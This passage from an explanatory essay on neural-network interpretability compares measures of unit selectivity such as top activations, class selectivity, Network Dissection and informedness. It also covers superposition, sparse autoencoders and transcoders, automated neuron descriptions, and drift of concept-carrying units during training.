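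Other measures depend on how strongly the unit responds. Suppose that its 60 strongest activations are all to cats and have the value 2, that its other firings have the value 1, and that it is otherwise at 0. The class selectivity index compares the unit's mean activation for cats with its mean for everything else:

(mean for cats − mean for others) / (mean for cats + mean for others)

The means are 0.66 and 0.01, so the index is 0.65/0.67, or 0.97 out of a possible 1. The table shows the same unit's score on each measure.

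| Measure | Score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cats among the 60 strongest images | 100% | How the unit responds to the other 940 cats and to weaker false alarms |
| Class selectivity index | 0.97 | How many individual images the unit gets wrong |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | That always answering "no" would score 99.9% |
| Hit rate | 60% | False alarms |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | Missed cats, and how rare cats are |
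| Informedness | 0.59 | How rare cats are |
| Precision | 6% | Missed cats |
| Hit rate with no false alarms allowed | 6% | Almost everything, if a single image has the wrong label |

The last measure uses a threshold just high enough to exclude every image without a cat. A unit that scores 100% on it is localist in the strictest sense, because it responds more strongly to every image with a cat than to any image without one.

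The most common method is to look at the images that activate a unit most strongly, and it is probably also the most misleading. This unit fires at something other than a cat 94% of the time, but a researcher who saw 60 cats in a row among its strongest images would naturally call it a cat unit.

### Overlap with the outline of a cat

A unit might also respond to the sofa in a cat photograph instead of the cat. We can check by looking at which part of the image activates it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this automatically for convolutional networks. Each unit in these networks applies the same weights at many positions in the image, producing a map with one activation per position.

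The method needs images in which people have outlined and labelled what they show. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for instance, counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, across all positions in all images. It enlarges the activation maps to the size of the images and marks the regions above the threshold. The score for a concept is then

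overlap = (pixels both marked and labelled "cat") / (pixels marked, labelled "cat", or both)

added up over the whole set of images. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. That is a low bar. If the marked regions and the cats cover equally large areas, a unit passes when about 8% of the marked pixels fall on cats. The method also can't recognise a unit for something that nobody labelled.

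For the last convolutional layer of one network, people who looked at the image regions that most activated each unit accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. These figures cover only the units that people had found interpretable.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts are easier to find in single units than in combinations of units. They replaced the 256 units in a layer with 256 random weighted combinations of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The combinations matched 80% fewer concepts, which is good evidence that training tends to line up concepts with individual units, at least in that network. But the combinations still matched a fifth as many concepts, so passing the 0.04 threshold doesn't show much on its own.

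Object detectors appeared mostly in later layers, while early layers had more detectors for colours and textures. Object detectors were also more common in networks trained to recognise scenes than in those trained on single objects. Networks that learned without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, which makes the 2012 cat unit look less typical of unsupervised learning.

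### One butterfly unit, measured several ways

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several of these measures to the same units. The team included Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells against Plaut and McClelland. They studied AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its designers gave the output layer one unit per category, so the question was whether the hidden layers had learned anything similar. The team recorded 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers while the network was shown 721,536 photographs, all of which it had classified correctly.

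None of the units was localist in the strict sense, which would require a unit to respond more strongly to every photograph in a category than to any photograph outside it. The unit that came closest responded more strongly to 8% of the monarch butterfly photographs than to any photograph of something else.

Yet this unit scored 0.90 on the class selectivity index, and 97% of the images that activated it most strongly showed monarchs. Of the 2,239 units recorded in its layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the index, but only 14 had more than 90% of their 60 strongest images in one category.

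Of the 60 images that most strongly activated a second monarch unit, 59 showed monarchs. Earlier researchers called a unit an object detector if this share was above 75%, so this one would easily have qualified. But the set contained 1,241 monarchs, and a threshold that admits only the top 60 images misses 95% of them. Monarchs produced activations over the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95, and 72 didn't activate it at all. A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also many more photographs of other things. About 120,000 photographs activated the unit to some degree, and roughly 99% of them did not show monarchs.

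The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for monarchs. Gale and colleagues report a "false-alarm rate" above 99% for this unit, meaning the share of its firings that were to other images. Its false-alarm rate in the usual sense, the share of non-monarch images that made it fire, can't have been above 9%, or its informedness would have been lower. Even 9% would mean about 65,000 false alarms against at most 1,241 hits, so at most about 98% of its firings were wrong.

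These figures look poor largely because monarchs were rare in the set, at one photograph in 580. Even a unit with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a precision of only 15%. If half of the photographs had shown monarchs, the unit with an informedness of 0.91 would have had a precision of at least 92%. No single unit was enough to identify a monarch, but some gave strong evidence of one, and a later layer could combine that evidence with the activity of other units.

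ImageNet divides domestic cats into several categories, such as Siamese and Persian, so when we score a general cat unit as a detector of Siamese cats, its responses to Persians count as false alarms. But other domestic cats make up well under 1% of the photographs that don't show Siamese cats, so a perfect unit for cats in general would still have scored about 0.99 on informedness for Siamese cats. The best unit scored 0.91, which means that none of the recorded units was a perfect cat detector. However, the team recorded only about 60% of the units in two of the three layers, so they could have missed one.

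### Selectivity for maypoles and chainsaws

The class selectivity index did worst in this comparison. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common category among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%. The index can be high for a unit that rarely responds to anything. If only one photograph activates a unit, and it shows a cat, the unit's index for cats is 1. The index can also be far too low for a unit that separates cats from everything else perfectly. If the unit's activation is 0.9 for every cat and 0.8 for everything else, its index is only 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06.

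Gale and colleagues also tested images that a computer generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Le and colleagues had used an early version of this method and obtained something like a cat's face. For each unit, Gale's team showed volunteers 100 generated images and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for less than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. Even when volunteers agreed, what they saw often didn't match the unit's responses to photographs. For one unit, everyone saw an object in the images, which they labelled "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most did show a retriever, but the unit's highest class selectivity was for monitors.

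The team then tested units that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the Network Dissection study, had identified as bus detectors. They used 100,000 photographs, 300 of them of buses. In one network, the unit with the highest overlap score responded to 99% of the buses, but also to 64% of the other photographs. Of the 100 images that activated it most strongly, 45 showed buses. In another network, none of the 100 images that most strongly activated the top bus unit showed a bus.

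This comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection, which measures where in an image a unit responds. ImageNet usually gives each photograph one label, so a street scene containing a bus might be labeled as something else. That could explain some of the false alarms, but it could hardly explain a unit for which the 100 most strongly activating images include no buses.

Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of choice. One standard they consider reasonable requires a unit to have, at some threshold, more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The unit in the worked example meets the first condition, with 600 hits and 400 misses, but fails the second, with 9,990 false alarms.

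### Remembering two things at once

Bowers and others had found much more selective units in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can keep earlier inputs in memory. Some of these units met the strict localist standard. Bowers's explanation is that a network needs such units when it has to hold several things in memory at once.

In the distributed code for four animals given earlier, the pattern for a cat is 2 2 1 1 and the pattern for a cow is 1 1 2 2. If both are active over the same units and the patterns add up, the result is 3 3 3 3. But a dog (2 1 2 1) and a horse (1 2 1 2) also add up to 3 3 3 3, so a later stage can't distinguish the two pairs. The sparse code in the same table has the same weakness, because a cat with a horse and a dog with a cow both give 2 2 2 2. Under the localist code, each pair gives a different sum. For example, a cat with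 a cow gives 2 0 0 2 and a dog with a horse gives 0 2 2 0.

Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. It can arise when several items are active at once, even in a network that stores only four. In later work on artificial networks, "superposition" instead means storing more features than there are units.

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with a small network that had to repeat lists of up to nine words. Each word had three letters, one from each of three sets of ten, so there were 1,000 possible words. The input and output layers each had one unit for each of the 30 letters and one to mark the end of the list, and between them were 200 hidden units. They varied how many words the network was trained on and whether it saw them one at a time or in lists.

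To find localist units, they took each unit's lowest activation for any word with a given letter and subtracted its highest activation for any word without that letter. A positive score means that every word with the letter activated the unit more than any word without it.

| Training | Units selective for a letter | Recall of unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | None | 81% correct |
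| 300 words, one at a time | None | 100% correct |
| 30 words, in lists | None | Very poor |
| 300 words, in lists | 33 units for 23 letters | Good |

The table counts units that scored above 0.1 in either direction. Four of the 33 were less active for their letter than for the others. A stricter threshold of 0.5 left units for 14 of the 30 letters. In five repetitions, only the combination of lists and a large vocabulary produced selective units.

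Bowers and colleagues think that the network trained on lists of 30 words handled ambiguous sums by guessing the most likely familiar words, which would explain why it failed on new words. There are 435 possible pairs of 30 words but 44,850 pairs of 300, so guessing no longer worked with the larger vocabulary and the network had to learn separate units for letters. An earlier study, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), found units for whole words as well as letters. The number of these units increased with the number of words the network had to keep active together.

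The experiment supports Bowers's explanation for why localist units can arise, because the same network learned them under one kind of training and not under the others. It is weaker as a model of how a brain or a network could develop a cat unit. Each letter already had its own input and output unit, so the hidden layer only had to preserve a distinction present in the input, whereas a cat unit would have to combine thousands of pixels. Units that are localist for letters are also still a distributed code for words, as in Plaut and McClelland's reading model.

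AlexNet is given one photograph at a time and only has to name one thing in it, which may be why Gale and colleagues found no localist units there. Networks trained on scenes have more object detectors, which fits this explanation because a scene contains several objects. But Gale and colleagues point out that the recurrent networks were far smaller than AlexNet, which alone could explain the difference. They also mention reports of very selective units in networks that generate images, where the catastrophe shouldn't arise.

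### Spider-Man in CLIP

None of the units discussed so far closely resembles the neuron that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The closest counterpart in an artificial network is in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in several forms.

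The most famous example is unit 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version of CLIP. It responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to images of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in an older network responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares unit 244's responses with those of the Halle Berry neuron, and OpenAI described the resemblance as "remarkable".

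The unit resembles the Halle Berry neuron in one important respect, which is that it can't be responding to just one shape or texture. CLIP was trained to match images to captions, and images often contain writing, so learning to associate the word with the picture would have helped it do this.

The unit is less like a cell for one individual in that it also responds to photographs of real spiders and to spider-themed icons, so "things to do with spiders" describes it better than "Spider-Man". The researchers found a unit for the television show *Friends* that responds to Jennifer Aniston, but they did not find one exactly for her. Some concept cells also respond to related people.

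A unit in CLIP and a neuron in a patient may both respond to a written name, but that doesn't mean that later stages use the response in the same way. The researchers found that writing a word on an object can make CLIP classify the object as whatever the word names. A patient whose neuron fires for the letters "Halle Berry" still knows that they are looking at a name.

The comparison between the Spider-Man unit and the Halle Berry neuron relies on examples. These can show that a unit responds to both pictures and words, but they don't establish its hit rate or precision.

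### Searches since 2025

In a convolutional network like AlexNet, each unit in the early layers responds to only a small patch of the image. Most newer vision systems are transformers, which can combine information from the whole image in every layer. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled the units in transformers by concept and found much the same order as in older networks, with colours early, textures in the middle and objects towards the end. The transformers had more units for objects in their middle layers than a convolutional network did. Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy thus seems to appear even in a network whose design doesn't impose it.

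*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tests whether any of the 2,304 units in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, stands for a particular medical diagnosis. Knauer and Rodner gave the network records of patients arriving at an emergency department and, for each diagnosis, ranked the units by how much information they carried about it. A unit's score for a diagnosis was −log p, where p is the fraction of units that carried at least as much information about that diagnosis as it did. The unit's selectivity was its score for one diagnosis divided by the sum of its scores for all of them, so a unit that stood out for only one would have a selectivity close to 1.

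The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. A weakness of their measure is that it uses ranks, so the best unit for a diagnosis gets the top score even if it carries very little information about that diagnosis.

*ConceptTracer*, a follow-up by Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), used the amount of information itself and a newer version of the network. Less than 1% of units were both informative about a diagnosis and selective for it to a degree that chance couldn't explain. The researchers also note that selectivity tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter. The selectivity of 0.73 would therefore probably have been lower with more diagnoses in the comparison.

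### Units that several networks have in common

A unit that develops with the same responses in two differently trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for such units in vision models with up to 5 billion parameters and language models with up to 30 billion. They gave two models the same inputs, correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other, and counted a pair as shared if each unit was the other's best match.

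Larger models had more shared units, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. Their number grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction that are shared falls by about 60%.

The shared units also became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed unselective or became less selective. In vision models, the evidence for this comes from asking a language model whether the 20 images that activate a unit most have one visual feature in common. This method has the same problem as looking at the 60 images that activate a unit most, so it can't establish that any of these units is a good detector.

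Dravid and colleagues ran a much better test for one unit in a language model. They picked a shared unit that seemed to respond to JavaScript and used it to search a different collection of code in six programming languages, about 6% of which was JavaScript. They ranked the pieces of code by the unit's average activation and selected from the top until they had as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, which is possible only if the hit rate and the precision are both high, and here both must have been close to 98%.

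They did the same with a unit from the same layer that wasn't shared between models. Its strongest examples had also looked like JavaScript, but its F1 score was only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 expected from picking code at random. It also responded to other web programming. Someone who had looked only at the strongest examples would have taken both units for JavaScript detectors.

The first unit is a detector by almost any standard, although the test averaged its activation over a whole piece of code and compared JavaScript with only five other languages. A large network can therefore develop a very reliable unit for a category that nobody labelled during training, so Gale and colleagues' failure to find one in AlexNet doesn't generalize to every network.

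In a convincing test for a cat unit, researchers would choose the unit with one set of images and measure it on another, whereas Le and colleagues used the same images for both. The second set would contain few cats and many foxes, small dogs and empty sofas. To pass, the unit would have to respond to most of the cats, in drawings as well as photographs, and most of its responses would have to be to cats.

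## Why do most units respond to more than one thing?

One unit in InceptionV1, a vision network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic because it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A unit that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

The best-studied examples are in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, examined seven models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable connections. They searched for units that respond to a two-word phrase such as "prime factors" but not to either word in other combinations. For each of the 21 phrases they tried, they found many units that seemed to do this almost perfectly.

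Then they tested the units on a much wider range of text. The unit for "prime factors" in the smallest model also responded to "International Coven" and to many other unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 might have concluded that the unit stood for beauty (*Schönheit* in German).

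The model can still recognise such phrases by using several units together. Gurnee and colleagues found three units in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly, but these differ from unit to unit, and the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text. This is a sparse code like the one for four animals, in which no single unit identifies a cat but two together do.

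### A unit for French

Some units do seem to have one meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found one that is active throughout French text and almost nowhere else. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting French but hardly affected other languages. Another is active at the word "return" only in programs written in Go, although many programming languages use that word.

The French unit also responds to French names in English text, so "French" may not be quite the right description. Gurnee and colleagues think that the unit is monosemantic but that this is extremely hard to prove. A researcher would have to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for exceptions. If the unit also responded to something very rare, a random sample would probably miss it.

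Other units responded to something broader than the researchers had in mind, or to something different. Several that seemed to stand for athletes in one sport responded to anything related to that sport, except that the hockey unit seemed to respond to Canada. Another unit separated the titles of scientific papers from other text with an F1 score above 0.95, but more than half of its activations came from section headings, so it probably responds to titles in general.

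### Asking a language model what a unit does

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in the language model BERT often seemed to share one simple concept, but that this pattern was not consistent across different collections of texts. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarizes this result by describing the concepts found in different collections as entirely unrelated. We would expect this of a polysemantic unit. Legal documents and film reviews contain different subsets of the things that activate it, so its strongest examples will differ too.

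Two years later, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each unit based on passages of text and the unit's activations on them. It then predicted the unit's activations on other passages from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people.

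About 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these more strictly, using both generated sentences containing words each explanation should cover and text that activated the unit. On average, a unit responded to 64% of the words its explanation covered, and only 50% of the items that activated it fitted the explanation. One unit that was supposed to respond to days of the week responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and also to something in a sentence about Philadelphia.

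Huang and colleagues also showed how a poor explanation could get a high score. GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five with the unit's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but the explanation says "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random passages have only a 0.5% chance of including one, so the mistake will almost never lower the score.

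A linear probe on 16 units with similar explanations reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for a probe on one unit. But a probe on 16 random units from a single layer reached 0.69. The information was apparently spread so widely that choosing units by their explanations made little difference. The researchers also found no evidence that the model used the units in the way the explanations implied.

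Since then, automatic description has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its method, compared with about $200,000 with earlier ones. The selection of descriptions has also improved. In 2024, Choi and others generated 20 descriptions for each unit of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one that best predicted the unit's activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues relied on these descriptions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), but still listed better automatic descriptions among the field's needs.

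Even in 2026, a description of a unit may be accurate for its strongest activations and still miss much of what activates it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses an automated test of how easily a judge can distinguish the text that activates one unit from the text that activates another. Units did well when the examples came from their strongest activations, and noticeably worse when the examples came from their whole range.

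Even a perfect description of every unit might not show where the model represents cats. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best unit for a concept need not have that concept as its best description. For example, the unit that best separates cats from everything else could be best described as "fur".

### Five features in two units

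The usual explanation for polysemantic units comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and others at Anthropic, 2022). A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as the presence of a cat. If there are more useful features than units, the network can give each feature its own direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and let the directions overlap. This is called superposition.

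The toy model has to pass n features through a smaller number of units, m, and recover them on the other side. If x is the list of feature values and W is a table of connection strengths, the units' activations are h = Wx. The model's estimate of the features is

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where Wᵀ applies the same connections in reverse, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂, with more weight on important features.

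With five features and two units, the model can space the features evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The table shows the activations of the two units when one feature is present at full strength. (The names of the features are only for illustration.)

| Feature | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Piano | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
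| Tree | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 is most active for cats, but its activation alone doesn't identify the feature. A value of 0.31 could mean a car, a tree, or a faint cat, and a value of −0.81 could mean a piano or a boat. Both units are polysemantic, but together they distinguish all five features.

To check for a feature, a later stage multiplies each unit's activation by that feature's entry in the table and adds the results. If there is a car, the check for "car" gives 0.31 × 0.31 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1. The checks for its two neighbours, "cat" and "piano", give 0.31, and those for "boat" and "tree" give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative numbers with zero removes everything except the car, which is left with a value of 0.69. Multiplying by 1.45 brings it back to 1. (The toy model does this last step by making all the directions slightly longer.)

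So the model makes no mistakes when only one feature is present. If there is a cat and a car, it still detects both, though it overestimates each by 45%. But if there is a cat and a piano, the activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, which gives 0.19 for the cat, 0.19 for the piano and 0.62 for the car. After subtracting 0.31, the model misses the cat and the piano and detects a car that isn't there.

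### Why rare features can share units

How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the five features is present in one picture out of 100, independently of the others. A model that gave one unit to cats and one to cars would miss every piano, boat and tree, for an average squared error of about 0.03 per picture. With the five directions, the model makes errors only when at least two features are present, which happens in about one picture out of 1,000. Its average squared error is about 0.0013, more than 20 times lower.

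If each feature were present in half of the pictures, the result would reverse. The five directions would have an average error of about 1.5, compared with 0.75 for the two dedicated units, even though those units don't represent the other three features. Rare features can therefore share units with little error, while common ones are better represented by units of their own.

Large networks have much more room for this than two units do. In a layer of 1,000 units, two random directions overlap by only about 0.03 on average, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the example. If ten other features are present, their effects on the check for "cat" partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. So the layer can store many more features than it has units, as long as only a small fraction are present at once.

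This theory fits what Gurnee and colleagues found in language models. A phrase such as "social security" is rare, and only one two-word phrase can end at any given word, so these phrases never occur together. That makes them ideal for superposition. But the feature for French is present throughout a French passage, alongside many other features, so it makes sense for the model to give it its own unit.

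Gurnee and colleagues found another sign of superposition in the connections. In the example, the model has to subtract a constant to remove false alarms. The researchers expected units in superposition to have strong input connections and a large negative constant, and they found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. These early layers seem to combine tokens into words and phrases, so they would have to handle a very large number of rare features.

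### Mixed units without a shortage

A unit can also be polysemantic when the model has enough units to give each feature its own, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a model has two units and only two features, cat and dog. A cat gives the units activations of 0.71 and 0.71, while a dog gives them 0.71 and −0.71. Each unit responds to both animals, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles.

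Training usually puts some pressure on features to line up with individual units, because each unit applies a threshold to its own activation. Bau and colleagues found that random combinations of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. But this pressure seems to vary with the details of training. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reports that some toy models became more monosemantic, with no increase in error, because training reached a different solution. Anthropic reports that its Softmax Linear Unit (SoLU), which changes how units compute their activation, raised the share of units that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60% with no loss of performance, although it may have made the remaining features harder to find.

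*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if the underlying features are sparse, activations can't be negative and there are enough units, each unit in the best possible code corresponds to one feature. If there are too few units, the best code is distributed. The theorem assumes that training finds the best code, but the toy models show that this isn't guaranteed.

### Feature directions and sparse autoencoders

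If superposition explains polysemantic units, a researcher looking for "cat" should look for a direction. In the example with five features, the direction for "piano" is −0.81 times unit 1 plus 0.59 times unit 2. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which directions matter or how many do.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It takes the list x of activations from one layer and converts it to a much longer list f of feature activations, most of which should be zero. Then it tries to reconstruct x from f. The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder:

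f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d f + b

Here Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. In the simplest version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

This sum is much the same as the one in Olshausen and Field's model of photographs, except that the encoder computes the activities in one step instead of searching for them. Each column of W_d has a fixed length and gives the direction of one feature.

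An autoencoder could recover the cat, the car and the other three features from the two units by multiplying their activations by the five directions and using −0.31 for every entry of c. It could learn to do this from the two units' activations for many pictures, as long as most pictures contained at most one of the five things. It needs no labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

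Bricken and others at Anthropic, and a separate team around Cunningham, applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023. The method also works on vision networks such as InceptionV1, where researchers already knew of units that respond to curves at particular angles, but some angles seemed to be missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings.

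Shabalin and Piotrowski found an especially large difference between transcoder features and single units for two-word phrases. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. For each of 1,500 phrases from web text, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the single unit that best detected it. The chosen units scored very well on a standard measure of detection, with an average area under the curve of 0.988. But the text that activated each one most strongly was the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the units.

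When the language model Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic units become active in one layer, and none of them is dedicated to red. A transcoder combined between two and four units into features that did respond specifically to red. This is only one example, but the theory of superposition predicts this kind of result.

### Features that split or fail to fire

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder can learn, and that choice affects which features they find. In a larger autoencoder, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, so "cat" might become "Siamese cat", "cartoon cat" and so on. There may therefore be no single correct list of features to find.

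Features can also fail to fire where they should, which researchers call absorption, and the penalty on activity helps explain why. Suppose the network has one direction for "cat" and another, at right angles to it, for what distinguishes a Siamese. To represent a Siamese with both, the autoencoder needs two features with an activity of 1 each, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions needs an activity of only 1.41, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ. Training will therefore favour a feature for Siamese cats that includes "cat". The general cat feature then won't fire for Siamese cats, so anyone using it to detect cats would miss them.

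The reconstruction is also imperfect, and it isn't clear what the missing part contains. Arora and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring a model's own units. It has also been hard to show that learned features are better for practical detection. Kantamneni and others reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared eight transcoders for different models with single units on such tasks, and the units did as well or better for every model.

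Perhaps the most serious problem is that the features depend on chance. An autoencoder starts from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different starting points learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this with pairs of transcoders. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other, but when each had a million, only about 22,000 did. If the million features were all parts of the network, training a second transcoder should have recovered more than 2% of them.

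Features that appear in only one of two attempts may still be meaningful. Many are easy to interpret, and there may be several good ways to divide up the same activations, much as you can describe a colour by its red, green and blue or by its hue and brightness. But such a feature is weak evidence that the network itself uses that concept, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents even their phrases and their "red".

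### The case for single units

More than half of the features that recurred in the 32,000-feature transcoders were what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features. The weights of a neuron feature closely match those of a single unit, both in what activates it and in its effect on later layers. In 13 publicly available transcoders, neuron features were a small minority of all features but accounted for a large share of the activity in late layers. In the Gemma 3 models, that share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

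A neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as the unit it matched. The transcoder kept the unit's stronger activations and dropped the rest, as a higher threshold would. This agrees with the result that units look monosemantic at their highest activations and mixed at lower ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried keeping only the most active units in a layer, around 50 at a time, and correcting the layer's output with one extra trained step. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behavior.

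Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, came to a similar view by studying circuits, the parts of a network that produce particular behaviours. They looked at how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". When they held all but about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 units at their average values, the model still favoured the correct verb almost as strongly as before. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

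Earlier comparisons made units look much worse, partly because they used a layer's output, which already mixes the contributions of all its units. Circuits made from the units' own activations were about 100 times smaller. The researchers also used a better method for estimating how much each unit contributes.

They then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 units that contributed substantially to the answer and hand-picked 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing a single unit in the capital group often changed the model's answers to questions of this kind.

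This is strong evidence that single units can help explain what a model does, but it doesn't show that each has one meaning. A polysemantic unit can belong to a small circuit because most of the things it responds to are absent from any given sentence. The descriptions of the 23 units suggest this happens. One unit in the Dallas group mainly responds to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". They are specific to this question only in combination with other units.

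The two-word phrases are also still a problem for anyone who wants to work only with single units. There are far more phrases than units, which is when superposition should occur. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's results supports this explanation. Some newer models divide their units into many groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token, so they can have many more units in total. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, single units matched the target phrase 20% of the time instead of almost never. With more units, more of the rare features seem to have their own units.

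### Do the same units carry a concept throughout training?

If a unit stands for a concept, we might expect it to keep doing so once the network has learned the concept. Testing this requires a way to tell real changes from noise. Wilam (2026) developed a method for this in *Calibrated concept profiles*, using OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, and applied it to 169 elements of Python, such as the *for* loop.

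For each element, such as the *for* loop, Wilam generated hundreds of short programs and averaged every unit's activation at the word *for*. Wilam then subtracted the unit's average for programs where the word has another role, such as in a comment. The difference measures how much the unit responds to the loop and not just to the word. Wilam expressed it relative to how much the unit's activation varies in ordinary code, so that units with large and small activations could be compared. The 5% of units with the highest values, 7,373 out of 147,456, are the loop's carriers. The carriers found with a second set of generated programs overlapped with the first by 84%, compared with 5% for random sets of units.

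The carriers did not correspond neatly to the word or to its role. Python also uses *for* in a shorter construction that builds a list, and the carriers for the two uses overlapped by only about a quarter. Carriers also tended to carry many other elements. Removing them made the model worse at predicting what the grammar requires next, so they do affect its behaviour.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked the carriers across 35 versions of the model saved during training. The carriers for all 169 elements were still changing at the end, although Wilam had predicted that they would eventually stop. For the 16 elements where Wilam could measure this, the model's predictions of what the grammar requires stopped improving within the first 4% of training, yet only about 14% of the carriers from that point were still carriers at the end.

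The changes were not completely random. Of the units that stopped being carriers, 57% later became carriers of the same element, compared with 17% of similar units that had not just left the set. Wilam concludes that the carriers at any moment are a changing sample from a lasting pool of suitable units.

Neuroscientists have observed something similar in animals, where which neurons carry a representation can change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. In both cases, the information can remain available even though different neurons or units carry it. In OpenCoder, a linear probe could distinguish the two roles of a word almost perfectly in each of the three trained versions tested. But Wilam trained a new probe for each version, so the feature direction may have changed along with the units.

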